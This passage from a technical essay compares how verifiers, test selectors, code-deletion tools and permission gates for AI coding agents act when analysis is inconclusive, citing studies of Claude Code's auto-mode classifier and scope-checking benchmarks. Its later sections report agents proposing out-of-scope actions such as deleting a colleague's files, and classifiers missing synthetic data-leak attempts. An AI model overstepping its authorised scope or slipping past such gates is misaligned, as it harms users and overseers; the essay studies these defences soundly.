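P ∧ ¬C,

which says that the program takes the path and breaks the safety condition. If no values satisfy the formula, the operation is safe. A large solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that none do, and a small checker inside the kernel confirms each step. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, because a wrong proof should fail the check.

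In the formula for the program with the 800-byte buffer, *u* is between 0 and 800 and *u* + (800 − *u*) is greater than 800. The two *u*s cancel, leaving 800 > 800, which is impossible. The full proof takes 33 steps, most of which handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Sun reports that such proofs made 403 of 512 previously rejected programs acceptable.

*VEP* (2025) instead has programmers annotate their code, then checks a proof based on the annotations. *Rex* (2025) replaces the separate static check with a safe form of the programming language Rust and run-time checks for properties such as termination. As Cai and colleagues point out, the kernel's safety then depends on Rust's own machinery being correct.

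### When the verifier itself is wrong

Rejecting programs protects the kernel only if the verifier is sound. Shachnai and colleagues ran an automatic checker, Agni, on the value tracking in 16 kernel versions and found 27 previously unknown bugs, which unrelated changes have since fixed. An attacker who finds such a bug may be able to load a program that reads or changes memory it should not touch.

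Six of the verifier's operations were unsound because each could leave out a possible value. No program could exploit this, since a step that all operations share happened to correct the error. The Exporter gate had the same weakness when a false edge from site 1 made up for the missing edge from site 2. In both cases, improving one part could expose an error in another. Shachnai and colleagues corrected the six operations so that each is sound by itself, which also made the verifier faster to check.

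Using proofs from developers requires a proof checker, which can also fail. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the kernel checker for Sun's design. Some of the checker's steps accepted the developer's conclusion without checking it, and a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid arguments. In tests, it loaded the same programs as the old checker, rejected the forged proofs and ran 1.3 times as fast. Keel still relies on the verifier to produce the correct formula and on the C compiler to compile it correctly.

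### Skipping tests that a change cannot affect

Running every test after every change to a program can take hours or even weeks. Regression test selection reruns only the tests that the change might affect. Selecting too many tests wastes computing time, but if it skips one that would have failed, the developer may not notice a new bug.

Legunsen, Hariri and colleagues (2016), in *An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution*, compared three ways to choose the tests, using 985 revisions of 22 Java projects:

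- Ekstazi, an existing tool, records which classes each test uses when it runs. It reruns the test if any of those classes changes.
- The class-level method links each class to every class that it mentions or inherits from. It reruns a test if a chain of links leads from the test to a changed class.
- The method-level method builds a call graph, by default with 0-CFA, and reruns a test if it can reach a changed class through calls.

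The table gives averages across the projects. A test counts as wrongly skipped if Ekstazi selected it and the static method did not.

| Method | Tests rerun | Total time, relative to running all tests | Revisions with a wrongly skipped test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekstazi | 20.6% | 68% | used as the standard |
| Class-level | 29.4% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Method-level | 43.8% | 695% | 10.6% |

The cruder of the two static methods was faster and safer than the other, a method-level analysis. Two projects account for much of the method-level analysis's average time, but even without them it took, on average, 1.66 times as long as running every test.

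The class-level method is safer because a test normally can't create an object unless a class the test depends on refers to that object's class. 0-CFA has no such safeguard when it fails to track an object. The default method-level analysis also excluded third-party libraries to save time, so it can miss calls that pass through a library's types. In one project, even with the simpler RTA, including the libraries raised the analysis time from about four times to 813 times the time needed to run all the tests.

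The class-level method relies on classes mentioning each other, but reflection lets a program use a class that no other class mentions. Suppose a test runs the Exporter program's `main` method, and a developer introduces a bug into `CsvExporter`. Because no other class mentions `CsvExporter`, no chain of links connects the test to it, and the class-level method skips the one test that would have caught the bug. Ekstazi would rerun that test because the test loaded `CsvExporter` last time.

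Such misses were rare in the study. The 0.2% comes from one revision in each of two projects, although in one of them the class-level method skipped every test that Ekstazi selected.

Shi, Hadzi-Tanovic and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection-Aware Static Regression Test Selection*, then measured how much time handling reflection adds, using 1,173 versions of 24 projects. Reflection was the only cause of wrongly skipped tests observed in the earlier study. Class-level selection that ignored reflection took 69.1% of the time needed to run all tests. The fastest purely static method that wrongly skipped no tests in the experiments took 85.8%, so it saved less than half as much time. Two methods that also used information from running programs took 75.8% and 91.2%, but the faster one could still skip an affected test if one test's result depended on another test having run first.

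When test selection ignores reflection, running the full suite later may be a better way to cover the tests it wrongly skips than handling reflection statically. Suppose a team makes ten changes a day for 100 days and its full suite takes an hour. At the average rates that Shi and colleagues measured, selection that ignores reflection would take 691 hours, and the fastest purely static method that handles it would take 858, or 167 more. Running the full suite every night would add only 100 hours and would also run tests skipped for other reasons, though up to a day late. A team can therefore reasonably skip tests on imperfect evidence, as long as it doesn't release the software before the full run.

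### Deleting unused code

Large companies also delete code automatically, which is close to what the agent asks to do with `CsvExporter`. In 2023, Meta described SCARF (Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework), which combines static references between pieces of code with records of what is in use. It can commit deletions and drop database tables automatically, and it prompts developers for information when it can't act alone. Meta reported that SCARF had deleted more than 104 million lines of code in a year. That figure doesn't measure how many of the deletions were mistakes.

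Joining the two sources means that code survives if either of them shows a use. With S for the static graph and D for the recorded calls, as before, a deletion can go wrong only if a real use is missing from both:

G \ (S ∪ D).

In the Exporter program, the static references alone would not justify keeping `CsvExporter`, but a usage record from last night's export would. `XmlExporter` appears in neither the static references nor the usage records, so the system could delete it.

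Combining static analysis with usage records works well here because usage records include calls made by reflection, which static analysis can miss, and static analysis can find ordinary calls to code that nobody used during the recorded period. The danger is code that is both rarely used and loaded by reflection, because both sources can miss it. For example, if a program loads its CSV export class by reflection and uses it only at the end of the year, 90 days of usage records would show no use in June, and the system could delete a class that the company needs in December.

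Version control makes such a mistake easier to repair because an engineer can restore the deleted class from the project's history. Dropping a database table is harder to reverse unless the company keeps a backup. Restoring the class also doesn't undo what happened while it was missing, such as a payment file that never reached the bank. For code of this kind, the usage records should cover at least one full business cycle before the system deletes anything.

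### Dismissing warnings about vulnerable libraries

Most programs include third-party libraries, and a scanner can warn when one has a known vulnerability. Many of these warnings don't matter, because the program never calls the flawed function. Reachability analysis looks for a route to that function in the call graph, and a security tool can dismiss the warning if the analysis finds none.

Automatically dismissing alerts about unused libraries could save a lot of work. *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (Foo, Yeo and colleagues, 2019) cites commercial vendors' reports that applications never refer to 70% to 80% of the libraries they depend on. But a wrong dismissal can be very expensive. In 2017, attackers breached the credit-reporting company Equifax through a known vulnerability in Apache Struts 2, a web framework.

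Foo and colleagues describe the method used in a product from their company, Veracode. Specialists first identify the function responsible for each vulnerability. The tool then computes in advance the call chains that lead to that function from the library's public API. For each customer, it builds a call graph of the customer's own code using class hierarchy analysis and rapid type analysis, adds reflective calls with constant names, and connects the graph to the precomputed chains. This is fast because the tool doesn't have to reanalyse every library for each customer. But it computes the chains for each library separately, so it misses a vulnerable function that only another library calls.

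To find more routes, Foo and colleagues ran the projects' tests and recorded the calls. The table gives the number of call sites from which a program could reach a flawed function.

| Java project | Static graph | With recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| helios | 1 | 3,616 |
| immutables | 5 | 5 |
| java-apns | 58 | 859 |
| retrofit | 6 | 6 |

The static graph missed most of the known routes in two of the four projects, but some of the recorded routes may exist only in tests. The table doesn't give a rate of wrong dismissals, because a tool dismisses a warning only when it finds no route, and the static graph had found at least one route in every project. The 3,616 call sites in helios could all lead to a few functions the static graph had already found.

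If the edges that Laursen and colleagues added in their JavaScript experiment are real, a tool using the original call graph would have wrongly dismissed three of 55 reachable vulnerable functions, or about 5%. The true share could be higher, because the improved graph still missed some recorded calls.

A missing edge can also cause an error when the tool recommends a newer version of a library. Veracode's product compares the two versions and warns the developer if the program calls code that has changed. If the graph lacks that call, the tool can wrongly treat the upgrade as harmless. The program's tests may catch this mistake, but they are unlikely to reveal that a dismissed vulnerability can be exploited.

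Rafieian and colleagues warn that people and coding agents may become overconfident when a tool omits calls without indicating it. A reachability tool could reduce that risk by dismissing a warning only if no unresolved call could lead to the library. It could keep the other warnings open at a lower priority, so that developers still upgrade those libraries eventually.

### What explains the different choices

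The table compares what each system does when its analysis leaves a gap.

| Decision | When the analysis can't settle the question | Harm from wrongly going ahead | Other evidence | Way to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load an eBPF program | refuses | an attacker may control the machine | a checked proof, in proposed designs | none that is reliable |
| Skip a test | skips it | a bug stays hidden for longer | a later run of all tests | run the test and fix the bug |
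| Delete unused code | deletes it if the usage records show no use | a feature stops working | records of use | restore the code |
| Dismiss a vulnerability warning | dismisses it | an attacker may get in | recorded calls, if someone collects them | reopen the warning, if someone notices |

Much of the difference between the eBPF verifier and test selection comes from how easily a mistake can be undone. Removing an unsafe program after it has run in the kernel may not undo what an attacker has done, so the verifier has to be right before the program runs. A skipped test does no harm by itself, and the team can run it later.

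But an undo helps only if someone discovers the mistake in time. A full test run reveals a wrongly skipped test within a day, and a missing class usually causes an error the next time the program needs it. A wrongly dismissed vulnerability may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it. Reopening the warning is easy, but the data may already be gone. Neither an easy undo nor strong second evidence therefore justifies dismissing such warnings based on a call graph alone. The number of warnings and the work needed to check them better explain the practice.

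The second source of evidence also works differently in these systems. A valid proof that an eBPF program never goes past the end of its buffer can allow a program that would otherwise be refused. A usage record showing that a program needs `CsvExporter` can block a deletion that would otherwise go ahead. But a lack of recorded use doesn't prove that code is unused, so deleting code on that basis is still a risk, made acceptable by the ability to restore the code.

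## Allowing, refusing or asking when an AI agent acts

The eBPF verifier and a test selector each make one kind of decision, so their designers could choose in advance what happens when the analysis is inconclusive. But an AI coding agent may ask to delete a class, discard edits, upload a report or cancel a job. Each action risks a different harm, and whether the agent's gate should allow it often depends on something outside the code.

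### Facts outside the code

`git reset --hard` returns a project's files to a recorded state. It is usually harmless if the developer has committed every change, but it destroys any uncommitted work. `git push` sends code to another repository, which is routine if the repository belongs to the team but leaks the code if it is confidential and the public can read the repository. The text of either command can be the same whether running it is safe or harmful.

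A gate also needs information about which rules apply and what they mean in the project. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents, and found 1,127 rules about things that software can observe, such as commands and file contents. Only 26.4% of these rules contained everything needed to enforce them. Another 64.2% depended on a fact about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on a fact about the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. The sample favoured recent AI-agent projects, so the shares may differ in other projects.

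Whether a rule takes effect can also depend on who wrote it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent ignores a project's settings file if the file would turn on automatic approval, so a developer who downloads someone else's project doesn't get looser permissions with it. ActPlane similarly lets an agent add rules for itself but not weaken those loaded before it started.

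### Looking up a fact instead of guessing

Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 human testers did, shows how a gate can use such facts. It relies on a language model that classifies actions, not on static analysis. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
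- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because people can review them in version control.
- Everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool outputs, which might contain hostile instructions. Without them, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent proposes cancelling a job by a number the user never mentioned, it may have looked the number up or made it up.

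The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Its second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions from its employees, on a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
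|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared branch.

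By August 2026, Anthropic had added lookups for both git examples, so the classifier doesn't have to infer the answer from the wording of the command. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the output of `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

Some facts will still be missing, so the defaults matter. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode treats a repository as private unless its host and name indicate otherwise, and treats as external any destination the organisation hasn't listed. Both defaults make blocking more likely. They resemble the rule for may and must facts, under which a cautious gate counts every possible secret but only protections that are certain.

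Some evidence suggests that this extra information helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about repositories and unsaved work, along with rules for handling data, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic added the facts and rules together, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

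When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. If false alarms were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce three in a row about once in 16 million tries, but in practice a misunderstood rule can block the same harmless action every time. A person has good reason to look whether the agent is persistent or the rule is wrong, and these requests for approval should be rare enough to get proper attention.

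### Rules that say what the facts mean

A fact about an action is of little use unless a rule depends on it. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They gave each agent 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. For each task, the benchmark defined which objects the agent was allowed to change.

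The agents proposed 143 actions outside those limits. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24, Qwen Code's 28 of 35, and Codex's 78 of 84. But for 132 of the 143 actions, neither the user's request nor any earlier output contained the rule that the action broke. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it proposed deleting some that belonged to a colleague. The checker approved the action, but blocked it when Yang and colleagues added a sentence limiting the task to the user's own files.

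They then had nine language models judge 227 of the recorded actions under a common procedure, varying the information each time:

| Information added to the request and the agent's actions | Out-of-scope actions approved |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Tool outputs and current facts about each target, such as its owner | 59% |
| A statement of what the agent may change | 9% |
| The statement and the facts | 1% |

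The facts alone reduced needless blocks from 25% to 16% but did not reduce misses. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague gives a checker no reason to block its deletion unless a rule protects colleagues' files. A rule can also fail without facts. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, so even with the rule, the models approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations. When they could also read the earlier output showing who owned each job, they approved 4%.

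Stating the limits helped the agents too. When Yang and colleagues included them in the requests and reran the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. But the added limits came from the benchmark's own answers and were always complete, whereas real users will forget some. The benchmark's original requests are also vague on purpose.

The wording of a rule also matters. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested two ordinary language models and 22 decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing any text. The test used 1,108 actions held back from a dataset of 2,643 synthetic actions, which two language models had labelled against 28 rules. Beno's company, Agent Approve, sells a gate of this kind.

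Each rule began as a one-sentence definition, and Beno then added examples and counterexamples. The rule on permanent deletion, for instance, now covers removing a folder even if it holds only temporary files, but not moving it to the trash, where a user can recover it. With the longer rules, the recall of one model, Jev 1.14, rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8% (from 77 to 12 of 252).

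The first interruption rate was high because the gate applied 23 rules to every action. Jev's false-positive rate was only 2.49% per rule, but one false match is enough to interrupt an action. On 16 new scenarios, recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and interruptions fell from 15 to 4 out of 60.

Moving a cut-off usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas clearer rules reduced both kinds in both studies. Beno's results probably overstate the gain, because the labels follow the same detailed boundaries as the longer rules. Some of the "misses" with the short definitions may have come from reasonable readings of them. The actions are also synthetic, so the interruption rates may not match those in real use.

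### Static analysis of tools and generated code

Static analysis can supply some of the facts that a gate's rules need. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that applies logical rules to facts about a third-party tool to decide whether an agent may use it. A simple rule might reject any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The facts come from the tool's description, its system calls, trial runs against mock services and, if the source code is available, static analysis.

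Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on eight benign tools and eight malicious ones. Without static analysis, the rules rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the benign ones. With static analysis, they also rejected a seventh malicious tool and two benign ones. One of the rejected benign tools was a terminal controller, which needs to run commands to do its job. Static analysis had reported what the tool could do, and the rules treated some of those abilities as signs of malice.

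ToolGuardian also judges particular uses of a tool. It can allow an agent to read a customer database or to update a project on GitHub, but refuse the update if the agent has just read the database, because the records could end up on GitHub. The rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, though Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together. A language model with the full written policy also got all 20 right. With the facts but not the explicit rules in its instructions, the model got 15 right, which fits what Yang and colleagues found.

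A gate can also scan the code that an agent writes. Meta's *CodeShield* searches generated code for patterns associated with more than 50 kinds of security weakness, and supports eight programming languages. It is part of a larger framework that Meta uses in production. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that the detector behind CodeShield has a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. The figures come from *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), whose researchers hand-labelled 50 pieces of generated code per language. The code came from that benchmark's test cases, so performance on other code may differ.

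Later studies of other static tools are less encouraging. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reports that people who checked 1,080 samples of model-written code found 61% of them secure. The tool Semgrep classified a similar share, 60%, as secure, but only 65% of its reports matched the human judgement of the same sample. For another tool, CodeQL, 61% of reports matched. If these figures count every verdict, CodeQL did no better than a tool that called every sample secure.

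*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that warnings were barely better than chance at identifying insecure code. Recall reached 80% to 94% only on tasks the researchers had chosen because static tools flag solutions to them.

Like other bug finders, a scanner such as CodeShield can justify a gate's decision to block code but not a decision to allow it. It doesn't help with deletions, since removing `CsvExporter` adds no insecure code for it to find.

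### Facts that change before the action

A gate can check a fact correctly but act on it after it is out of date. Suppose an agent reads that a copy of a dataset has passed validation and asks to publish that copy. Before the gate carries out the request, someone adds a note to the dataset's record, or a second validation fails. Either event changes the record, but only the failed validation makes publishing unsafe.

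*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to handle changes that occur before an agent's action takes effect. The researchers tested 16 operations, such as deleting files and granting access, in a real PostgreSQL database, and timed each change to fall just before the action took effect. A global check blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. A version check blocks it if the record the agent read has changed. A condition check rechecks the facts that make the action safe, such as whether the data still passes validation.

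| Check | Harmless changes that caused a block | Actions with unsafe effects | Requests completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Global | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The condition check did best because it ignored changes that didn't affect safety. The percentages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a version check would block needlessly elsewhere.

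A condition check protects only against the dangers written into it. Zheng, Long and colleagues tried five dangers that the conditions did not cover, and the check blocked none of them. One resembles the `CsvExporter` case. The rule allowed an agent to delete a file whose record showed no references. A new job had just started to use the file, but the database stored that reference in a different table.

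Adding a search of the other table fixed the problem when the new reference was already there. The search failed in all 100 trials in which another program was still saving the reference as the deletion began. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock, so that one waited for the other. The lock raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

The version check can also fail if it relies on the agent to report which version it read. Some of the small models in the study often reported the wrong version number, and 4.9% of all decisions then led to an unsafe change. No decisions led to an unsafe change when the system recorded the version itself.

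The information a gate returns after blocking an action can also affect whether the agent tries again. In another experiment, the same researchers blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often the models retried. Models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data, compared with 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and were shown the current value.

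### When to refuse

Even with good rules and fresh facts, some uncertainty usually remains. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the cost of the harm and *B* the cost of refusing a harmless action. Refusing a harmful action costs nothing. The expected costs are then

- *pH* if the gate allows the action;
- (1 − *p*)*B* if the gate refuses it.

Refusing is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which gives

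*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the gate should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. The threshold rises to about 9% if the harm would be ten times as bad, and to 50% if the two are equally bad. Beno's gate used a cut-off of 0.5 for every rule, which is right only if a needless interruption is as bad as the harm and the model's scores match real frequencies. Beno did not test whether the scores match, and lists other cut-offs as an open question.

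The formula also shows how much a lookup can help. Suppose 5% of an agent's hard resets would destroy unsaved work, each doing 1,000 times the harm of a needless refusal. Without `git status`, the gate should refuse every reset, including the 95 in every 100 that would do no harm. Running `git status` first lets the gate refuse only the five harmful ones.

How much harm a needless refusal does depends on what the agent can do instead. Anthropic reports that a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to a single retry. Broader restrictions can be much more disruptive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without strict limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. The limits reduced the agents' success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, raised their running costs by 16% to 167%, and made seven of the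 tasks impossible. These figures measure the effect of a whole policy, so they don't give a value of *B* for one refusal.

### When to ask a person

A gate can also ask a person, at a cost *A* for the interruption. Suppose the reviewer stops a share *h* of harmful actions and never refuses a harmless one. The expected cost of asking is

*A* + *p*(1 − *h*)*H*.

Comparing this with the other two costs gives a range of *p* in which asking is best:

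*A* / (*hH*) < *p* < (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + (1 − *h*)*H*).

Below the range, the danger is too small to justify the interruption. Above it, the harm that the reviewer would let through is worse than refusing. The table uses *H* = 1,000, *B* = 1 and *A* = 0.2, so an interruption is a fifth as bad as a needless refusal.

| Share of harmful actions the reviewer stops | Asking beats allowing if *p* is above | Asking beats refusing if *p* is below | Asking is best |
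|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02% | 0.79% | between 0.02% and 0.79% |
| 13.6% | 0.15% | 0.09% | never |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. With a reviewer like that, the gate should make its own decision. The range exists only if

*h* > *A*(*B* + *H*) / (*BH*),

which is just over 20% here. When *H* is much larger than *B*, the right-hand side is close to *A*/*B*. A reviewer who sometimes refuses harmless actions would have to catch more than that.

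The formula treats *h* as fixed, but alarm fatigue may lower it with each question, a cost that *A* should include.

Some designs ask for confirmation whenever a fact is uncertain. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that tools label whether data contains personal information, and an "unsure" label would trigger a request for confirmation. Under the cost model, this is a good policy if the doubt is small or the reviewer is very reliable. If "unsure" means a 50% chance of a serious leak, the gate should refuse, at least until someone finds out what the data contains.

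### The decision on `CsvExporter`

The agent's request to delete `CsvExporter` now reaches a gate that uses a 0-CFA call graph. The graph shows no caller for the class, but it has an unresolved reflective call at site 2, where the cast allows any of the three exporters. If no evidence favours one exporter over the others, the gate might estimate a one-in-three chance that the program needs `CsvExporter`.

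That number is a guess, and a tool's confidence score might be no more accurate. But refusing is better than asking even the attentive reviewer whenever the chance is above 0.79%, so the gate can choose between the two without an accurate figure.

The table compares the possible responses, using the same costs as before and a few more assumptions. Reading the configuration file costs 0.05 and settles the question. A reversible deletion goes through tests that cost 0.1 and expose 90% of harmful deletions before release. If the tests miss one, engineers can quickly restore the class, so the harm is 10 instead of 1,000.

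| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Delete at once, with no way back | 333 |
| Ask a reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful actions | 288 |
| Ask a reviewer who stops 90% | 33.5 |
| Refuse | 0.67 |
| Delete reversibly, after tests | 0.43 |
| Read the configuration file, then decide | 0.05 |

Reading the file is by far the best option because it replaces the guess with a fact. The file names `CsvExporter`, so the gate refuses. It should tell the agent that site 2 loads the class named in the `exporter` setting, currently `CsvExporter`, because an agent that receives only "permission denied" may well try again.

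If the agent asks to delete `XmlExporter` instead, the file contains no reason to refuse. The gate can approve the deletion if no other unresolved call could load the class and the gate has read the file that the company actually deploys. If there is still a 1% chance that the program needs `XmlExporter`, the expected loss is about 10 for an irreversible deletion, about 1 for refusing, and about 0.11 for a reversible deletion with tests. When a small doubt remains, it is therefore best to delete the class in a way that engineers can undo.

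The tests have to include a run of `main` with the deployed configuration, because a suite that only exports PDF files would pass even if both of the other classes were missing. If a failed export could mean an unpaid supplier or a missed legal deadline, the harm stays closer to 1,000 than to 10, no matter how quickly engineers restore the class.

If the gate can't read the configuration file, for example because each customer keeps their own, it should refuse for now and ask a specific question of someone who can find out the answer, such as "Does any customer's configuration name `CsvExporter`?" That person then supplies the missing fact rather than approving the deletion on a hunch. When the chance of harm is one in three, asking a reviewer only for approval is better than refusing only if the reviewer stops more than 99.8% of harmful deletions.

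The configuration file can also change between the check and the deletion. The gate should check again, when the deletion takes effect, that the deployed configuration does not name the class, and configuration changes should have to wait for the same lock as the deletion. After the deletion, a simple test can reject any new configuration that names a class the program no longer has.
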